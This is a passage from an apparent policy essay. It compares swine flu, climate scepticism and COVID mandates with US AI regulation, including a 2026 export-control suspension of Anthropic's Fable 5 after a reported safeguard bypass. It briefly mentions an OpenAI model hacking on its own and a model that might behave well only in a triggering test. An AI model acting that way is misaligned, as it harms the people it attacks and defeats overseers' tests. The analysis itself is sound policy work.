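In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a review of these decisions for the government, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) blamed Sencer more than Ford. In their chapter *Reflections*, they note that Sencer staked the CDC's reputation on the programme, and that neither he nor his superiors seem to have considered the possible consequences. A television reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". They expected this loss to hurt new programmes in preventive medicine more than the agency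 itself, because critics would accuse the CDC of crying wolf.

Sencer had focused on the worst case, a repeat of 1918. Almost all his advisers thought it more likely that there would be no pandemic, in which case the CDC would have to answer for side effects and lawsuits with no benefit to point to. Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine immediately but waited to inject it until an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer and Millar reply that influenza could have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate, and that overreaction is the better mistake when lives are at stake. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that their states could have planned and finished vaccination within two months of a second outbreak, which might or might not have been fast enough.

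The programme also shows how a policy that began with scientists can come to look political. Ford did not invent it to win votes, but many people assumed that he had. In 2006, Sencer and Millar wrote that the press conference and the photographs of Ford getting his shot had been mistakes. Swine flu hardly mattered in the election, according to *Califano Comes In*, another chapter of the 1978 review. It mattered more to Democrats who followed health policy, many of whom saw it as typical Republican deception and incompetence. One of them, Joseph Califano, became health secretary under President Jimmy Carter and removed Sencer within weeks.

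Califano tried to repair the damage by making the next decision in public. In February 1977 he let reporters and television crews watch experts discuss whether to resume ordinary influenza vaccination for people at high risk, and then followed the experts' advice. The *New York Times*, which had called the swine flu programme a fiasco, approved. Congress was harder to persuade. When the government asked it for $15 million in 1978 to vaccinate high-risk groups, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a proposal from the people behind the swine flu programme.

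The false alarm clearly weakened the CDC's standing with legislators and journalists for a couple of years, but nobody has shown that it kept large numbers of people from getting later vaccines. UPI (2009) reported that historians described an enduring backlash against mass vaccination, but they would need vaccination rates to prove it. Influenza vaccination became more common among older Americans after 1980, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting and general backlash.

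### Why Republicans came to doubt climate change

Swine flu disappeared before either party could build a long campaign on it. Climate change persisted, and Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that messages from Democratic leaders drove much of this shift.

They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014, and for each year from 1986. They then used software to search news coverage for possible causes, including statements by leading politicians of each party. To see which came first, a researcher can fit an equation like this one, shown here in its simplest form:

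scepticism now = a × scepticism last quarter + b × Democratic messages last quarter + other influences

A positive b means that scepticism tends to rise after Democrats speak up more. The researcher then runs the test in reverse, to see whether rising scepticism leads Democrats to speak up. In a passage quoted by ZME Science (2020), Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic messages were the most consistent predictor of scepticism, among both Republicans and the public as a whole, and that shifts in opinion followed the messages rather than preceding them.

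This order of events does not prove that the messages caused the doubt. The fourteen years contain only 56 quarters and include a severe recession, when people may have had less patience with environmental problems. Democrats also tended to talk about the climate when they wanted to pass a law, as in 2009, when the House approved limits on greenhouse gases. Republicans who became more sceptical that year could have been reacting to the speakers, the proposed law, or both.

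Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans recruited online. Participants read a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change along with a cue from a Democrat or a Republican. Big Think reports that the cues made some participants more sceptical. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but it measured immediate reactions to a short text, and such reactions often fade.

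The main rival explanation is that Republicans became sceptical about climate change because companies with a financial interest paid people to manufacture doubt. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that a handful of scientists obscured the evidence on subjects from tobacco smoke to global warming. Other researchers have traced corporate money to groups that opposed climate policy.

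Both explanations could be true. Voters who want to reject a Democrat's warning need a reason to give, and a misleading report paid for by a company can supply one, but only if someone repeats it to them. News coverage shows who spoke but not who paid for the research they relied on. Merkley and Stecula's results make it unlikely that industry campaigns acted alone, but do not rule out that Democratic messages had so much effect because those campaigns had already given voters reasons to reject them.

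Party cues influence opinion on some scientific questions more than others. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to news strongly predicted whether conservatives doubted climate change but had no influence on whether they doubted evolution. He also found that opinion about climate change shifted with the amount of ideological debate, over time and between countries. The two issues probably differ because people learn about evolution from their churches and schools long before they hear a politician mention it. Few Americans grew up with a settled view of AI, so their opinions may be as open to party cues as opinions about climate change were in the 1990s.

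### Trust in doctors after COVID

COVID tested the effect of strict rules on a much larger scale. Governments closed schools and businesses, required masks, and later made some people get vaccinated to work or enter restaurants. Critics say this destroyed trust in public health. The measures could have reduced trust, put people off other vaccines, or led legislators to weaken health agencies, and the evidence differs for each.

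*Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) draws on 24 rounds of an internet survey with 443,455 participants. The share with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, with declines in every demographic group studied.

Part of the fall may be a return from an unusual high. Doctors were seen as heroes in April 2020, and Gallup found that the share of Americans who rated their ethics highly rose from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020. But by 2023, another poll put that share well below its pre-pandemic level. Perlis and colleagues also changed their question in August 2022, from how far participants trusted doctors to handle the outbreak to how far they trusted them "to do what is right". Among 4,001 people who answered both versions, the answers were strongly correlated, but they would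 be even if everyone gave slightly lower ratings on the new question, so the change could still have shifted the average.

The survey did not test whether mandates caused the fall. When 200 people with little or no trust explained why, 35% of their answers were about doctors putting money before patients and 27.5% about poor care. Only 13.5% mentioned outside influences and agendas, the category most likely to include politics. Evidence from China also casts doubt on mandates as the cause. Perlis and colleagues cite a large study in which trust in doctors there rose markedly during the pandemic, under some of the strictest rules in the world. However, people in China may hesitate to voice criticism.

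Party loyalty cannot explain most of the fall either. In mid-2023, about 51% of the Democrats in the survey had a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals, compared with 39% of Republicans and 36% of independents and others. The 12-point gap between the parties is much smaller than the overall fall of 31 points, so many Democrats must have lost trust too.

The loss of trust matters because trust predicted whether people got vaccinated. In 2023, 69% of people with a lot of trust had received or intended to get an influenza vaccine, compared with 46% of everyone else. Among people not yet vaccinated against COVID, those who trusted doctors were more likely to have got the vaccine by the next round of the survey, even after allowing for age, income and other differences. A loss of trust during one emergency can therefore make people less likely to follow advice in the next, even if their opinion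 of the disease has not changed.

### Did mandates put people off other vaccines?

*US state vaccine mandates did not influence COVID-19 vaccination rates* (Rains and Richards, 2024) tested for this kind of spillover by comparing states that required some people to get a COVID vaccine with states that banned such requirements. Rains and Richards found no significant effect on uptake of the required vaccine. But in the mandate states, fewer eligible people got a booster, and fewer adults and children got an influenza vaccine in the 2021–22 season, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*. They concluded that mandates can discourage people from getting voluntary vaccines.

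This would be strong evidence for the critics of clumsy rules, but it depends on one choice in the analysis. Rains and Richards compared states as though they had the same COVID vaccination rate. That seems fair until one considers that a mandate may raise the rate. Suppose that in each state, half of the people who willingly get a COVID vaccine also get an influenza vaccine:

| | Willing to get a COVID vaccine | Actually got one | Got an influenza vaccine |
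|---|---|---|---|
| State with a mandate | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| State with a ban | 70% | 70% | 35% |

In this invented example, the mandate raised COVID vaccination by ten percentage points and did not change anyone's mind about influenza. Yet among states with a 70% COVID vaccination rate, the one with a mandate has fewer influenza vaccinations, so the mandate appears to have reduced them.

Fitzgerald, in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, takeup*, reran the analysis without that adjustment. The results reversed, and uptake of boosters and influenza vaccines was significantly higher in the mandate states. He warns that this does not show that mandates helped, because states that adopted them differed from the others in many ways. But the reversal leaves little support for the claim that mandates turned people against other vaccines.

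The comparison group is another problem. In *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (2026), Brosi, Tung and colleagues concluded that COVID vaccination increased when governors banned proof-of-vaccination requirements by executive order. Perhaps some people were more willing to get a vaccine once nobody could force them to, or once a governor they liked had taken their side. If the bans had this effect, the states with bans do not show what would have happened without a policy.

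Research from other countries suggests that mandates can raise uptake of the vaccine they require. Karaivanov and co-authors found that first doses rose quickly after Canadian provinces announced that many public places would require proof of vaccination. Mills and Rüttenauer studied COVID certificates in six countries, comparing each with a weighted mix of similar countries without them. Uptake rose in some of the six but not all, and it rose most where it had previously been low. Neither study measured whether people who got vaccinated because of the rules trusted their government less a year later.

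These findings conflict less than they appear to. A national certificate required for cafés and trains is hard to avoid, while many American state mandates covered only certain groups, such as health workers. Indoor mandates in American cities seem to have achieved little, and Pharmacy Times' *US Vaccine Mandates During COVID-19 Did Not Raise Vaccination Rates* suggests one reason is that people could avoid a city's rules by eating in the next town. Timing matters too, because a mandate cannot persuade people who are already vaccinated. Rains and Richards also had too little data to detect a small effect.

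The foreign results are a reason not to judge an AI rule only by whether firms obey it. A licensing rule might make every company comply but make engineers less willing to report faults voluntarily. However, the COVID evidence does not justify assuming that compulsion has this effect.

### What legislatures did next

The clearest consequences of COVID are in state law. CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests* describes a Boston University study of 3,574 vaccine bills introduced between 2019 and 2023. The annual number rose from 386 in 2019 to 1,154 in 2021. Republicans sponsored 86% of the 1,513 bills meant to weaken vaccine requirements, funding or access. This was true whichever party controlled the state.

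States adopted only 138 of those bills, about 9%, and 377 laws that promoted vaccination. But some of the restrictive laws limit what officials can do in the next emergency. Idaho, the state with the lowest kindergarten vaccination rate, gave its legislature control over which vaccines schools require, according to KFF's *A Look at Recent Changes to State Vaccine Requirements for School Children*. In 2026 Nebraska enacted a law requiring local health commissioners to get written approval from a majority of the elected county board or city council before taking certain measures, including distributing vaccines.

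The latest count suggests the reaction has limits. Between August 2025 and July 2026, state legislators worked on 84 bills to reduce vaccine requirements or widen exemptions, and 17 bills would have banned all mandates, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026). No state enacted a sweeping ban. Arizona's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. States enacted only two minor bills on requirements and exemptions, though Louisiana and Oklahoma began requiring that autopsy reports on children who die suddenly list their recent vaccines.

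Distrust of federal health advice has also moved from one party to the other. The federal committee that recommended the swine flu programme in 1976 still advises on vaccines, and many state laws automatically followed its recommendations. The Trump administration changed the committee's membership in 2025, and that December the committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns. Between August 2025 and July 2026, eleven states and the District of Columbia, all with Democratic legislatures, enacted laws that let them follow other medical authorities, although Democrats had defended federal health advice in 2021. Pew's polls on the government's ability to regulate AI show a similar reversal.

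Fewer children now start school with all their vaccines. Measles vaccination among kindergarten children fell from about 95% before the pandemic to 92.5% in 2025, according to Families USA's *An Advocate's Guide to Vaccine Access* (2026). The unvaccinated share rose by half, from about 5% to 7.5%, and 39 states are now below the 95% needed to protect a community. The United States has had its worst measles outbreaks in more than three decades. Nobody can say how much of this comes from resentment of COVID rules, because children also missed appointments during the pandemic, and politicians and activists spread doubts about vaccines that no state's COVID rules had required.

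### Is AI the new COVID?

On 24 September 2026, two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the magazine UnHerd published *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026). Lind argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. He prefers separate rules for its uses in medicine, commerce or defence to new legislation for the technology as a whole. In support, he notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had both recently said that prosecutors could use existing laws.

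Lind makes Khan's position sound closer to his own than it is. In the post he quotes, she also wrote that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts" while they enforce existing law. The existing law he relies on is also inadequate for catastrophes. A court can make a company pay for a defective product after someone has been hurt, but no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions.

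Others use the comparison as an openly partisan cue. In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), the conservative activist Gary Bauer writes that AI has real dangers but suspects that Democrats are spreading fear before the midterm elections, as he believes they did with COVID in 2020. He admits to knowing nothing about Coxon, then dismisses the warning by recalling wrong predictions by "radical leftists." This reasoning lets readers reject the warning without considering whether it is true.

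The word "panic" fits COVID badly. The disease killed more than a million Americans, so people who feared it in early 2020 were right about the danger, even if some of the rules went too far. That is why others have used the comparison with COVID to support warnings about AI. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) answers a writer who compared the present to the first weeks of the pandemic, when most people had not yet noticed what was coming. It objects that he could not explain how AI would cause harm beyond job losses.

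The comparison holds in some respects. In both cases experts asked for action before the evidence was complete and risk losing trust if they sound more certain than they are. Suspicion about financial motives may also do as much harm to AI warnings as it did to doctors. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) points out that heads of AI companies are themselves calling for regulation, and a sceptic can easily suspect them of seeking an advantage over smaller rivals.

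The comparison with COVID fails in one respect, which is who has to obey the rules. COVID measures closed people's churches and their children's schools, while a testing requirement for frontier models applies to a few companies. An overbroad AI rule would make the comparison more accurate, particularly if it restricted how ordinary people may use a chatbot.

The parties have not yet divided over AI as they did over COVID. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, but Republican governors helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. Even if Republicans made up 30% of respondents and everyone who did not want such standards was a Republican, more than half of Republicans (16 of the 30 points) would have supported the standards. Agreement on that scale may not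 survive a long campaign by one party, as opinion on the climate shows, so advocates have a reason to find sponsors in both parties before they need the votes.

The swine flu programme is a closer match for AI than COVID is, because officials in 1976 were also preparing for a catastrophe that nobody could yet see. Neustadt and Fineberg's advice to prepare at once but wait for a trigger could apply to AI. A government could train inspectors and give them legal powers now, then impose the most burdensome rules only when a model passes a specified test for dangerous abilities. But influenza usually kills people in some places before it reaches others, which gives health officials time to act. With AI, the first clear sign of danger might come too late, and a model might also behave well in the test that is meant to trigger the rules.

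## Two tainted federal interventions in AI: Biden's 2023 order and the 2026 Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the American government forced a frontier model off the market without the kind of agreed trigger that Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended. Biden's October 2023 order, a much milder attempt at federal oversight, had lasted less than fifteen months. Many people saw both measures as political, the 2023 order because Biden had signed it and the 2026 order because of the company it affected.

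### What Biden's order asked of developers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main requirement for AI companies was to give the government information (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department had to collect reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Each company had to describe its training plans, how it guarded the model against theft, and the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself. The section on these reports gave officials no power to delay or block a release.

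Until the department wrote its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the general model threshold in less than two weeks:

10^26 operations / 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

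Probably no model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed, so the reporting duty burdened very few companies at first.

The rest of the order was far broader. The order runs to 36 pages and covers workers' rights, discrimination, privacy, competition and the government's own use of AI. Most of it instructs federal agencies, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government. "Overbroad" describes it poorly because it covered many subjects but burdened little private activity.

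The order's breadth still made it easy to attack. Biden put the reporting duties in the same document as a promise that AI policy would reflect his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". A Republican could want the government to know about dangerous models and still object to that promise. The party pledged in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Some critics also disliked the legal basis for the reports, the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War.

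### The revocation and what outlasted it

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation, according to CIO Dive. On 23 January he told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and in July 2025 he signed an order against "woke AI" in government, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

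Trump's cancellation of Biden's order is weak evidence that a clumsy order provokes a backlash. He cancelled dozens of Biden's orders at once, many of them unrelated to AI, and would probably have cancelled a five-page order on frontier models too. The fact that Biden issued the order may have mattered more than its contents. A law would have been safer, because a president cannot repeal one alone.

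The compulsory reports, the narrowest part of the order, ended. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The voluntary work continued. The Biden administration had created an AI Safety Institute alongside the order, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", but it kept testing models. California's legislature also adopted the order's 10^26 threshold in SB 53.

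Federal officials have shifted more generally from talking about AI safety, such as making systems respect human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also notes that some tasks in an order Trump signed in June 2026 resemble tasks in Biden's. The association with Biden seems to have discredited the word "safety" for longer than it discredited government testing, which a Republican White House took up again within seventeen months.

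### From a cancelled signing to a ban in three weeks

The White House changed its mind because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and agencies, so that they could repair their own systems first. The White House then drafted an order on testing such models, and on 20 May it invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign it the next day.

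*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him that morning with an industry concern that voluntary tests could become a licensing system. An anonymous source said that Trump hated regulation and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

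That remark is unusually direct evidence that the reputation of safety advocates can count against a rule, even a voluntary one. But it comes from a single source, and the delay lasted only twelve days. On 2 June Trump signed a very similar order, with the government testing period cut from up to 90 days to 30.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is three pages long and concentrates on cybersecurity. It gave agencies sixty days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could choose to give the government access before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under a further clause, nothing in that section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing,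 preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and Fable 5 to the public. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass one of those safeguards, and their report reached the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June that used export controls to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It could not check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

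The directive lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to DW and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity to it. The company also offered government testers early access to its most capable models, staff to help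 them, and computing power for their research. Ten days before the directive, Trump had called this kind of cooperation voluntary.

OpenAI faced milder limits. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), it announced that, at the government's request, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group had about twenty partners, all approved by the government.

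### Why the directive looked political

When the directive arrived, Anthropic was already in a legal battle with the Pentagon. The company had insisted on limits to military use of its Claude models, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company. On 5 June the administration also told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some experts saw this as a response to the same dispute. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that outsiders could hardly tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

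The government also had not published any standard that Fable 5 had failed to meet. Agencies had until 1 August to decide which models needed scrutiny, and the directive came ten days into that period. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* observed that this was at least somewhat inconsistent with the administration's plan for setting thresholds.

Anthropic argued that rival models could do the same things. It tested several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but independent security researchers supported its general argument. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* explains that determined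 attackers can get past the safeguards of any current language model, so no frontier model could stay on the market if the government required perfect resistance.

The comparison with rival models covers only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. Officials also had to consider what a skilled attacker might do with the same bypass, because the model behind Fable 5 was better at hacking than its rivals. Anthropic concluded that the bypass exposed none of the hacking abilities that set the model apart. It also reported that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

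### The government's reasons

Officials said little in public, and their letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. According to Transformer, the same official said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the NSA had verified the bypass. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to the model. Anthropic's statement did not mention China, and Forecast International found it curious that officials would have kept this from the company.

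If these reports are accurate, the government had better reasons than its critics assumed. Anthropic itself thought the underlying model too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Amazon reported that one of those safeguards could fail, and as one of Anthropic's largest investors, it had little reason to invent a problem. If officials had waited for the test due on 1 August, the public could have used Fable 5 for seven more weeks. The official's estimate of a few weeks also proved right, which would be surprising if officials had meant to ruin the company.

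No statute let officials block the release of a dangerous model, so they used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. As written, the directive barred a British engineer in San Francisco from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. Transformer argues that the government wanted to stop everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model off. If so, the directive was clumsy partly because Congress had not passed a better law.

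The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against a simple grudge, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon. They should also affect what an observer believes about the danger. In the earlier invented example, a woman's belief in the danger fell from 40% to 25% when she learned of a rule that hit only one company. Suppose she now hears that the government has restricted a rival's model as well. She thinks this had a 0.5 chance of happening if the danger is real and a 0.25 chance if it is not:

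belief after = (0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.125 / 0.3125 = 40%

After the news, she returns to her original belief. She may still wonder why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. One explanation is the feud, and another is that OpenAI agreed to a request, while Anthropic, the official told Axios, had already turned one down.

### Whom the critics blamed

The directive put safety advocates in an awkward position. Many of them, along with Anthropic, had long argued that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Transformer agreed that such a power might be necessary but called this "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Officials had acted after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, under a law written for another purpose.

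Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had argued that the order of 2 June would create compulsory licensing whatever its text said. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Even the administration, he wrote, did not seem to know what safety standards it would accept.

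Amodei had also given the government an argument by writing, earlier in June, that it should have the power to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity. Vincent Carchidi, the analyst who wrote Forecast International's article, thought this made even excessive government concern seem reasonable and might weaken any lawsuit Anthropic brought. He suggested that Amazon's report could pass for the outside assessment.

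That reading is generous, because a report on one bypass is much less than an assessment of the whole model. Amodei had also demanded protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which the directive did not provide. Carchidi quoted that condition, but a busy official might remember only that Anthropic's chief executive wanted the government to block models. Leicht described the same problem with warnings about pathogens, whose hedges can also be forgotten.

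Critics mostly attacked how the government had used its power. Even AI Village, which thought the directive did far more harm than good, accepted that countries may regulate their AI companies. It objected that the shutdown took a tool away from the people who repair software, many of them volunteers outside the United States. On the day of the directive, Anthropic repeated that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. When the controls ended, it called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI objected to making government control of access the long-term default but was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

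Anthropic lost its best product for almost three weeks and then asked for a law, whereas owners of banned cars in Milan turned to the party that opposed the ban. Anthropic had a commercial reason to ask, because a company that officials can shut down without explanation gains from written rules. It had also already wanted such a law, so its response is weak evidence of how a company that opposed regulation would have reacted.

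Foreign governments had more reason to lose trust. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the directive took it away days later. Chatham House argued that such unpredictability obstructs international cooperation on AI risks. A European official could accept that Mythos was dangerous and still conclude that depending on American models or safety rules was unwise.

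Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted something like the directive seventeen days before it came. Rozenshtein had criticised state safety bills, but in an article on 26 May he and Frazier warned that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise and overreach. They saw a choice between careful regulation now and panicked regulation later. A law passed a year earlier might have prevented the directive, but signing the testing order on time probably would not have, because agencies would still have had until 20 July to write their test.

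After Amazon's researchers reported a flaw, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product within days. Other companies could respond by looking for fewer flaws or telling the government less about them, an effect that would be harder to observe. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance. Anthropic, by contrast, has so far invited outside researchers to submit bypasses and worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating them. The scale would measure how far a bypass goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. If it had been in force on 12 June, the company and the government could at least have debated the flaw using the same four criteria.

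### What polls can and cannot detect

No pollster seems to have asked the same question about AI regulation just before the directive and again just after it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions a 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, but one figure cannot show a change. Navigator polled before and after the directive, but its two polls were ten months apart.

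The rise in support for more regulation between Navigator's polls makes a large and lasting loss unlikely, since something else would have had to produce an even larger gain to hide it. It cannot rule out a small loss. If two surveys each question 1,000 people and true opinion is evenly divided and does not change, the usual margin of error on the difference between them is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

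If the directive had reduced support for safety rules by two points, the drop would have been too small to detect, even without the other news of those months. Many users may also have blamed Anthropic for the shutdown or seen it as a trade dispute, in which case it would not have affected their opinion of safety rules.

### The bills that followed

Legislators' behaviour is easier to trace. In late July, about three weeks after the controls ended, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They had developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that was public by June, so the directive cannot have been the origin of the whole bill.

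The bill would supply much of what critics had found missing in June. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks through rules open to public comment, and would license private organisations to check the companies' work. The under secretary could also raise the compute threshold as technology changes, which would help keep it from becoming outdated.

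According to a summary on PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Under that definition, officials would have had to argue that Fable 5 threatened harm on this scale, instead of citing national security without details.

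Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office collected endorsements of the FRONTIER Act in *What They're Saying*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had rejected the earlier draft, considered the bill an improvement. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected that the bill would preempt state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

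That July, an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own. Members of both parties responded on 23 July with a "kill switch" bill, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Roll Call, 2026). Its sponsor, the Democrat Ted Lieu, said it was needed to prevent catastrophic harm. Many people had criticised the government six weeks earlier for forcing one model offline, and members of both parties were now proposing to let it do so by law. The hack is a simpler explanation for the proposal than the directive is.

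By September the Senate was working on a similar power. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

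The right to go to court would protect companies from unexplained decisions like the one Anthropic faced in June. Senators may have included it for that reason, but a right of appeal is so common in American regulation that they could easily have written it without thinking of Fable 5.

The Senate talks were already under way when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and an online campaign against safety groups followed. Cruz had planned a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The resignation may have sped up the senators' work. The midterm election campaign also gave both parties a reason to respond to public concern about AI.

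In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote that whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents required a strong response. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and room for stricter state laws. They did not mention the directive, either as a precedent or as a mistake to avoid. If the directive had become a serious embarrassment, they would probably have distanced their proposal from it. This suggests that by September the incidents had replaced the directive as an argument, at least among people who wanted a law.

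The directive therefore did not stop members of both parties from proposing strong powers over frontier models, but nobody can say whether it encouraged them. Without the July hack, the same legislators might have shelved their bills, or they might have pressed on because events in June had shown what happens without a law. The sponsors' private discussions would be better evidence than the order of events, but they are not public.

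Passing an AI law has proved much harder than proposing one. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published another proposal, but it was still only an outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government had shut down Fable 5 five months earlier without a law written for the purpose.

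## Whether radical demands help or hurt moderate ones

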